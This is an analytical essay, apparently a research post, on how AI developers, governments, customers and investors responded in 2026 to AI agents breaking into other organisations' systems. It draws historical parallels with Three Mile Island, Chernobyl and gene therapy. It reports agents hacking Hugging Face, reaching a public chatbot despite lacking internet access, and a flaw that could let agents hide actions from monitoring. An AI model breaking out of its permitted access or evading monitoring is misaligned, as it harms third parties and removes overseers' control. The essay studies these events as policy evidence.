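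On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. Given those dates, the pause probably covered mid-August. If so, Anthropic was distinguishing itself from OpenAI when its own training was paused or had only recently resumed, which outsiders could not have known.

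OpenAI's second pause followed a much smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent being tested on searching for information found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its defences to look for others. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

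Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says this second pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident to the resumption. Counting from 25 September, when OpenAI announced the halt, gives six days. The Associated Press reported that the company decided to halt that same day, but an OpenAI employee wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that at least part of the halt had begun earlier. The pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters item, dates the incident to 2 September, almost certainly a misprint for the 20th.

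| Measure | Period | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's emergency restrictions | From 20 July, lifted gradually | Research in which frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | In force on 18 and 26 August; restart date unclear | One reinforcement learning run |
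| OpenAI's slowdown on Astra | From 7 August | Development and release of one model |
| Anthropic's training pause | Several weeks between late July and early September | Training of unreleased models |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 6–11 days, ending 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models |

The biggest gap in this record concerns the largest run, which OpenAI still had on hold on 26 August. Reports of the October resumption cover reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models in general, but don't mention this run. It may have started on 1 October, or before or after that date.

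OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 20–25 days in total, about 30% of the time between 20 July and 1 October. That share overstates how much the company slowed down, because the first pause covered only one kind of training on some models, and research that didn't involve those models could continue.

Releases continued too. By 11 September, five weeks after the slowdown on Astra, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November it released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the new Astra second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the two companies that had paused held the top two places.

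After its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic announced the six-week pause in pretraining recorded in the title of StanislavKrym's post. That pause affected a more basic stage of training than the summer pauses had, and it came four months after the first break-ins. If alarm had worn off by the autumn, the pauses would probably have become narrower.

### What governments did

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) raised the question of whether the break-in would finally lead to regulation. By early December there had been a lawsuit, several proposals and some international declarations, but no binding federal limit on training.

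The strongest federal action of the year came before the break-in. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for an accident. They kept those models from customers for about as long as any developer later paused its training.

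By contrast, OpenAI slowed Astra in August under its own policy. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

After the break-ins, members of Congress called for new measures, including one named the AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The break-ins gave supporters of these bills an obvious example to cite, but the bills mainly target a danger that Sanders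 and Casar could have identified without the break-ins.

California's lawsuit is much more clearly connected to the break-ins. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case is undecided, but if the state wins, OpenAI could face the kind of penalty that slows a developer down in Tan's model. The lawsuit can't explain the summer's pauses, because the state filed it six weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

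State laws on frontier AI were mostly under way already. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Its governor signed that law in July, almost certainly too soon for the break-in to have shaped it. These laws don't require anyone to stop training, but they could make later failures more visible, and the audits might catch problems like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

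International responses came later and were less demanding. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera (2026). Altman had appeared before the UN Security Council in September, the same week OpenAI announced its second pause. The break-ins may have made such requests more urgent, and sharing alerts is a fitting response to them, but governments had been holding summits and signing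 declarations on AI safety since 2023.

Governments responded to the failures later than developers and did much less. Developers could therefore end nearly all the restraint in 2026 whenever they chose.

### Why the developers stopped

OpenAI gave somewhat inconsistent accounts of its reasons. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that they were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable. But in its 18 August post, OpenAI named the break-in first, then Astra's cyber capability, as the two developments behind the changes. Eight days later, it listed the delay of its frontier training runs among the steps it had taken in response to the incident.

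The Hugging Face break-in explains OpenAI's emergency restrictions and two-week pause better than concern about Astra does. OpenAI imposed the restrictions on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, and began the pause later that month. It didn't conclude that Astra might be dangerous until 7 August, though staff may have had earlier hints.

OpenAI would probably have slowed work on Astra even without an accident. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, the company has promised to stop development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has better safeguards. Preliminary tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already tightened controls under the policy in June because its models were approaching the Critical level in biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’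 cyber risk*.

The reason for the hold on the largest run is harder to determine. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment, which sounds like a lesson from the break-in. But it also cited signals from "upcoming model progress", which suggests it was worried about what the next model could do.

The break-in may have contributed to the Astra slowdown, even though the written policy would have been reason enough. The attack was also evidence of what the agent could do, and several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the Critical threshold. People who have just watched their agents break into another company will probably also read an ambiguous test result more cautiously.

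Anthropic's pause is clearer evidence. The company had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Six months later it paused after its own models misbehaved. Some of its preparations had begun earlier, when it started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. But the misbehavior seems to have prompted the pause itself, which the company's promise no longer guaranteed.

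A less flattering explanation is that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another break-in could bring lawsuits and scare off investors, so they had good reason to show that they controlled their products. They also had good reason not to fall behind competitors. Together, these motives favoured a short, well-publicised pause.

The pauses were short, which fits the idea that the companies wanted applause, but the timing of their announcements fits it less well. A company that wanted applause would normally announce a pause when it began. Both companies revealed their summer pauses only afterward, and OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed in October. Investors also weren't all pushing for caution. Some of Anthropic's wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, although another told Axios that the warnings were credible. The share sales probably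 affected how long the companies were willing to stop and how they described the pauses, more than whether they stopped at all.

### How well the argument did

These responses give considerable support to the view that failures would buy time. In early July, OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed within days, as expected under patch-and-ship. After the larger failure, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back its biggest run. Its closest competitor also stopped some training, and no law forced either company to do so.

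OpenAI also became quicker to react, whereas warning fatigue would have made it slower. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting in late May and the emergency restrictions of 20 July. In September, the company halted training within five days of an incident in which, by its account, an agent had only sent some questions to a chatbot. OpenAI was under more pressure at the time than that incident alone would have caused, because the government websites were in the news that week. The company also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared.

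The opposing case is that these pauses last only as long as the security engineering takes, even if the underlying alignment problem would take years to solve. In September, OpenAI made resuming conditional on closing a gap in its network controls and testing the fix. It then barred internet access during frontier training. These are containment measures, and they amount to a patch, although a slower and more careful one than usual.

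The summer's measures didn't hold for long either. OpenAI announced its improved security on 18 August, and an agent got past it on 20 September. This could be a reason to pause again, as OpenAI did, or a sign that two weeks had never been enough.

OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not decisions each company makes as it goes along.

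It is also unclear how much the restraint depended on the failures being visible. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions the day before it told the public, but this is weak evidence that it would have acted without exposure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret. September is better evidence, since OpenAI itself disclosed that an agent had reached the chatbot. Even then, outside researchers were searching for traces of its agents, and Transluce said it had found signs of an attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so developers now have to assume that outsiders may discover failures they don't disclose.

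On balance, visible failures led to more restraint in 2026 than critics of the argument had reason to expect. But the summer provided only thin evidence that this restraint delayed frontier development. A two-week pause in one kind of training could easily be absorbed by ordinary schedule delays. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run could have mattered much more. If it lasted from late July to the end of September, it postponed the run by more than two months, but if OpenAI lifted the hold soon after 26 August, the delay was closer to five weeks.

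## Whether customers, investors and the public pulled back

Demand for AI was growing so quickly before the break-ins that it could have kept growing even if they frightened many customers. A pullback would therefore show up as slower growth after July 2026, not necessarily as a fall in demand. The news broke in mid-July, so June is the last month it can't have affected. If the failures caused a slowdown, it should be larger for OpenAI and Anthropic than for other developers, and larger for unsupervised agents than for chatbots.

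### How many businesses use AI

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI purchases by more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product. By this measure, adoption rose from 55.2% in August to 55.9% in September. It reached 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), an update by Ramp's lead economist.

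Adoption had risen by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September, or about one point a month. At that pace it would have risen two points between August and October, but it rose about 1.6. Even if fear of agents explains the whole shortfall, that fear stopped only about 340 of Ramp's 85,000 businesses from paying for AI.

This measure is better at detecting reluctance among new customers than among existing ones. A business that cut its use by 90% but kept one subscription would still count as an adopter. The index also misses free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of American businesses.

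Unlike Ramp, the US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses. It asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, and gets a much lower figure than Ramp. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against treating the gap as an error, because the two sources measure different things in different groups of businesses. The relevant evidence here is whether each series changed direction.

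The U.S. Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so it covers the whole panel in six surveys and each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The table shows the average of the two-weekly figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* for each complete round of six surveys. The last round begins with the survey covering 13–26 July, when the break-in became public.

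| Surveys ending between | Average share of businesses using AI | Rise from previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 and 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – |
| 8 February and 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 3 May and 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 26 July and 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

Adoption sped up after the break-ins and passed what businesses had predicted. In surveys from December to early May, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6% were using it. Adoption might have risen even faster without the break-ins, but nothing in the earlier figures suggests a much steeper rise was coming.

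Later Census figures are harder to compare because on 19 October the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with an executive order. Reported use was 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two surveys after the change.

Health care and social assistance businesses used AI more than the average business throughout the year, even though mistakes in health care can kill people. Kent Applied found that their lead narrowed from 2.9 points in the first round of surveys to 1.8 in the last. Their higher use is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption in dangerous work, because the Census question counts a clinic as using AI even if it does so only for paperwork.

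### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic lost customers

Ramp also reports the share of businesses that pay each developer. Its May and June figures come from *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* and *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and its July figures come from *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

| Month in 2026 | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
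| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp revises its figures as more transactions arrive. It first put August at 39.8% and 43.8%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

OpenAI had stopped gaining business customers before the break-in. Its best month in the table was September, when it disclosed dozens more incidents and began its second training pause. The gain was probably due to GPT-6 Astra, which it was selling by then. The bad news didn't cause a visible loss of customers.

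Anthropic's record offers slightly more evidence of a pullback. Its growth nearly stopped in August and September, when it was disclosing incidents, and picked up in October. But its monthly gains had already shrunk from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June, before anyone outside the developers knew about the failures. August is also a slow month for business.

One set of figures for the autumn does look like customers leaving OpenAI. Businesses pay for heavy AI use by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's share of token spending among a smaller group of Ramp customers fell from 44.2% to 35.1% between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in those four weeks OpenAI paused training and then postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

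However, OpenAI was also getting much cheaper. Its share of the tokens that businesses used fell only from 40.2% to 37.2%, while total use rose by 37%. These figures imply that customers bought about 27% more tokens from OpenAI than a month earlier and paid it about 14% less. Anthropic's volume grew faster, by about 46%, so a few customers may have moved some of their work. But Kharazian reports that over October as a whole, token spending grew more at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). Comparisons of single weeks are too unstable to show which company was gaining.

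If the displacement argument is right, developers that customers see as less restrained should gain business. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, fits that pattern: the share of Ramp's businesses paying it jumped from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. But Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular consumer agent, which would mean customers came for an agent rather than to avoid agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their customers. Use of platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points a month over the summer, with no jump after July.

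A better test would compare developers that had incidents with developers that didn't, but there was no clean comparison group in 2026. Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot had incidents too, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Most of these companies were also releasing models or changing prices, which could hide any loss of customers caused by the failures. A comparison between vendors would also miss a drop in demand for AI in general.

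### Why spending grew slowly

AI spending by Ramp's customers disappointed investors after July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the top 1% of spenders had cut their median monthly spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Kharazian described the data to Fortune (2026) as a "crack in the AI thesis". The drop came one month after the break-ins and looks like the dip that people hoping for a slowdown would want.

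Most of the reported drop in August may not have happened. Ramp had warned that the August figure could change, and its index now puts it at $8,568, above the July figure published at the time. The index rose to $9,568 in September and about $10,200 in October. Spending by the median firm rose from $14.74 per employee in August to $16.32 in October.

Growth was still slow given the high expectations for AI. Total AI spending reached a record in October but rose only 1.65% from September. Kharazian gives four reasons: a few companies account for most spending, it isn't spreading far beyond technology and finance, prices are falling, and engineering departments are spending less than at their summer peak even though they use AI more. He doesn't mention fear of agents.

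Businesses bought more AI as prices fell. The average price of a million tokens fell by 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68, and by about another fifth between late September and late October, while volume kept growing faster than spending. Price cuts driven by competition or cheaper technology explain these figures much better than a loss of confidence among customers does. If customers had lost confidence, developers might also have cut prices to win them back, but customers would have bought less.

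Businesses also moved towards less capable models during August, when frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%. The companies that spoke to Ramp said standard models did the job for less money, though fear of the most powerful systems could in principle produce the same shift. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already shown how much price matters. It was the best model available in July, but it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship and made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a cheap specialised model, Jev, that won a percentage point of the market within a month of its release.

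Companies had started rationing AI before the break-ins. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (June 2026) reported that Uber had capped employees' use after spending its annual budget for Anthropic's coding agent in four months. Amazon had told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

The totals are especially hard to interpret because about 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Within Ramp's sample, 1% of the businesses that pay for AI is fewer than 500 companies, most of them backed by venture capital. If some of those companies hired more engineers or switched to a cheaper model, the change in total spending could easily hide caution among tens of thousands of others. This concentration also means that a failure would only have to frighten a few hundred technology companies to hurt AI developers. These companies understand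 agents well and have built much of their work around them.

### How much companies let agents do alone

A business can become more careful without spending less, by requiring a person to approve what its agents do. The best evidence of a pullback is a survey about such approval. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% said yes to one or the other in July, and 56% in August.

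A drop of 19 points is large enough that, if both surveys had used random samples, about 50 answers in each would make chance an unlikely explanation. But different kinds of company may have answered in August, and two surveys can't show whether the change lasted. Plumb suggests another cause, that companies lack good ways to judge whether an agent is reliable. A company may have learned that from the news or from its own agents' mistakes.

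Still, the timing, size and subject of this change fit a reaction to the break-ins, and no other customer data fit so well. The restraint was mild, since more than half of these organisations still allowed or planned unreviewed changes, and they kept investing in tools for testing agents. A company that adds human approval gets less work from its agents but keeps paying for them, so the developer loses little revenue.

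Advice to companies was similar. In August, TechTarget advised technology managers to find out what an agent could do once connected to their systems and how quickly they could stop it. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, interviewed security professionals about the break-in and concluded that it had changed how people talked about agents without reducing their enthusiasm. Many of them work for security vendors, which profit when customers worry about agents but keep buying them.

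Spending on customer service suggests that companies did not pull back. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks much of this may be for chatbots. If so, companies were putting AI in front of customers, where mistakes are embarrassing and easy to publicise, when frightened companies would have been expected to remove it. But these systems may be much less autonomous than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and managers may reasonably consider them a different kind of risk.

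Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, uses Sunday use to estimate how much work AI does unsupervised. Agents that ran around the clock would do about a seventh (14%) of their work on Sundays. Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. Stevens infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

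Sunday use probably rose even though its share of total use fell, because weekday use grew faster. Even if Sunday use had stayed flat, growth of 56% in total use over the period would have lowered the share that far, and total use grew by 37% in a single month that autumn. The fall in share therefore doesn't show that companies switched off unsupervised agents after July. With only two quarters to compare, we also can't tell whether the share fell before or after the break-ins. The more useful implication is that most businesses weren't yet relying on agents that ran unattended, so they had little to withdraw when such agents caused trouble elsewhere.

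Insurers had become wary before the break-ins. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. The break-ins could make such exclusions more common. A business that can't insure its agents has to pay for their accidents itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm that expects to bear more of the damage adopts a risky technology later, so exclusions could slow deployment more than bad publicity does. They would mainly affect the businesses that use agents, and only indirectly the developers that train them.

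### Consumers and voters

Consumers took up personal agents in large numbers after the break-ins. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse about a month after it confirmed its own model's break-in. CNA quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, in September for subscribers to its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects.

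Neither product existed before July, so nobody can compare its popularity before and after the news. More people might have signed up without the news, and some who opened an account may never have let the agent do anything. But connecting an agent to one's email takes a lot of trust, and millions of people were willing to do it within weeks of the news. Chatbot use also grew. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, up from just over 800 million a year earlier.

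People may have become more worried but carried on regardless, as they do with social media. A poll would be good evidence of increased worry only if it had asked the same question in, say, June and October. Even then, the break-ins wouldn't explain all of a rise, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index* had already found nervousness growing. Herd's argument requires worry to affect decisions, but consumers' most frequent decisions, about which products to use, showed no sign of it.

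The public can also express concern about AI by voting. Democrats swept the elections of early November 2026, and shares in SpaceXAI fell afterwards. Kharazian attributes that fall to Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration rather than to voters' views on AI. Voters weigh dozens of subjects when they choose a party, so the result alone can't show whether AI agents influenced anyone's vote. The bills pending in Congress are a better guide to political pressure.

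### Investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, ten weeks after disclosing the last of its four break-ins and three days after California sued OpenAI. Investors paid about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Investors knew about the failures, the training pauses and the possibility of lawsuits when they bought. They may have wanted a discount for those risks, but it evidently wasn't large enough to prevent a successful sale.

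Economists usually measure the effect of bad news on a company with an event study, which calculates

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from movements in the wider market

If a share rises by 3% on a day when the market's movement would normally lift it by 1%, the abnormal return is 2%. The method works poorly for the break-ins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, and Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so a single security test would hardly affect their value.

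The 8% rise in Anthropic's shares when it later announced a delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it is an obvious case for the method. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week of the sale and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. An 8% rise in a day is not very unusual for a share that moves this much. A newly listed company also has no trading history from which to estimate its expected return. The rise does make it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster, which matters to developers who fear that any restraint will cost them their funding.

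Construction of data centres continued too. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, and Axios reported that investment in AI was one reason the government had revised its estimate upwards. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, but its data stop in mid-2026, just as the break-ins began. Later sales figures will also take time to show any effect, because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them. Much of what they installed in the autumn reflects decisions they made before July. If the break-ins made them more cautious about building, the effect would appear mostly in 2027.

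## Technologies that public accidents or distrust held back

The agent break-ins happened only months ago, so nobody can yet know whether they will slow AI for years. Some older technologies, including nuclear power, gene therapy, genetically modified crops in Europe and passenger airships, did lose years after an accident or a public scare. In each case, part of the slowdown might have happened anyway, and the rest helped safety only if people used the time to work on it.

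### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Poberejsky and Gex note in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024) that people living nearby received less radiation on average than they would normally get from natural sources in two days. The accident terrified people but did little physical harm, so it fits the definition of a warning shot well.

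American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people think ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The table totals yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | 124 | 7 | 42 |
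| 1974–78 | 41 | 46 | 70 |
| 1979–83 | 0 | 54 | 81 |
| 1984–88 | 0 | 13 | 109 |

Of the 41 orders in the second period, 28 came in 1974. In 1978 utilities ordered two reactors and cancelled 13.

Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (2011) traces the collapse mainly to economics. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and by about 3% afterwards. Utilities had planned for the faster growth, so their spare capacity at peak times, normally 15–20%, reached 35% by 1975 and stayed above about 30% until 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a plant that takes a decade to build. Building times had also lengthened, from about seven years in 1970 to twelve by the end of the decade, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Costs also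 rose in France, Germany and Britain, without a comparable accident.

Poberejsky and Gex blame the accident much more. They note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor costs much more than cancelling a planned one. However, many reactors ordered in the boom of the early 1970s were under construction by 1980, so any slump then would have come while they were half-built.

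Poberejsky and Gex also compared the United States with a weighted combination of other countries to estimate what would have happened without the accident. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today. When they also count the research they estimate the country lost, they calculate that nuclear power would supply about 94% of American electricity instead of 18%. This is hard to believe because the industry's customers had cancelled more reactors than they ordered in the five years before the accident.

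A crude estimate of the accident's effect on cancellations is much smaller, at eight reactors. If utilities had kept cancelling at the 1974–78 pace, they would have dropped 46 reactors in the next five years, and they dropped 54. The true effect may be larger, because utilities had already cancelled the weakest projects. The accident may also have prevented a later revival, which a count of cancellations would not show. Still, most of the slowdown had begun before the accident.

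The Three Mile Island accident barely interrupted the use of reactors that companies had already ordered. The regulator granted no full-power operating licences in 1979, but it granted two in 1980 and 47 over the decade. Nuclear output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990. Even the plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. Companies could likewise finish the data centres they have started, even if an accident discourages them from starting more.

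### Chernobyl and the coal that people burned instead

Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned for days, and fallout spread across much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, estimated how much the disaster slowed nuclear power. They looked at the 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly growth in each country's operating reactors before and after the accident. Growth fell by between 0.3 and 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on how they allowed for economic growth and earlier trends. Their worldwide figure uses the smallest estimate:

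0.301 reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 missing reactors

Makarin and colleagues estimated the effect on health using satellite measurements of particles in the air. When a nuclear plant opened, the haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15%, presumably because power companies burned less coal and other fossil fuels. They converted this into life expectancy and calculated that each missing plant led to the loss of about 816,000 years of life, or 318 million years across all the missing plants. They warn against taking the figure literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and they couldn't estimate how many meltdowns the missing plants would have caused.

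The count of missing reactors has a more serious problem, because a before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed after 1986 to Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues extended the earlier American trend and found 173 missing reactors in the United States. But utilities had ordered the reactors in that trend in the 1960s and 1970s, and they placed their last order in 1978. From 1986 onwards, they cancelled only nine. Chernobyl could account for the other 164 only if it prevented a recovery in orders, and no recovery had begun in the eight years before the accident. The 141 million life years attributed to the 173 reactors make up 44% of the worldwide total.

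There is better evidence that Chernobyl changed politics, and that an industry that stood to gain from the public's fear helped turn it into votes and speeches. After the accident, a given member of Congress tended to vote against nuclear power more when fossil fuel companies had donated more. Makarin and colleagues did not find this pattern before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against nuclear power, about one extra speech per member every eight months, while members sponsored by other unions did not. Most of the increase came in 1987, as an election approached.

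Countries reacted very differently. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, contrasts Italy with France. Italy held a referendum in 1987, in which 70–80% voted against nuclear power on each of three questions, and it closed all four of its plants by 1990. France kept building and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown in countries that weren't democracies in 1985, and none in their simplest comparison.

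Some of the response to Chernobyl made reactors safer. Engineers studied and upgraded every reactor of the same design, and governments promised to tell each other about accidents that might cross borders. Countries also installed systems to shut reactors down faster (GZERO Media, 2026). But these improvements came from investigating the accident and repairing existing plants, which countries could have done while continuing to build new ones.

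The lack of new plants probably made nuclear power less safe. Countries that stopped building kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues found that older reactors have more incidents. Engineers calculate that the newest designs would suffer core damage at most 60 times in 100 million years of operation, compared with 1,000 times for the older generation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that because the industry built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs, it also learned more slowly how to build cheaply and safely. An AI pause could do similar harm if customers kept relying on older, less reliable agents while developers held back better ones.

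Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much harm substitutes can do. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk was about $0.2 billion a year.

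### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working copy of a gene into a patient's cells, often with a modified virus as the carrier. Doctors began the first trial in 1990. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died of organ failure four days after treatment. According to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, the adenovirus that carried the gene had triggered severe inflammation.

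In January 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended all seven trials under way at his institute (Hollon, *Seeking Safer Treatment*), and the university later closed the programme. The investigations also showed that researchers had hidden or neglected bad news. Over the previous seven years, 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill, but researchers had reported only 39 of those cases promptly, as the rules required (both figures from Distillations). Many volunteers were already seriously ill, so the treatment may not have caused most of these cases. But regulators could not judge that without the reports, and they tightened their monitoring.

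Public and private funding then dried up, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. Guangping Gao, a gene therapy researcher, told Science News that the field entered a "five-to-10-year dark age".

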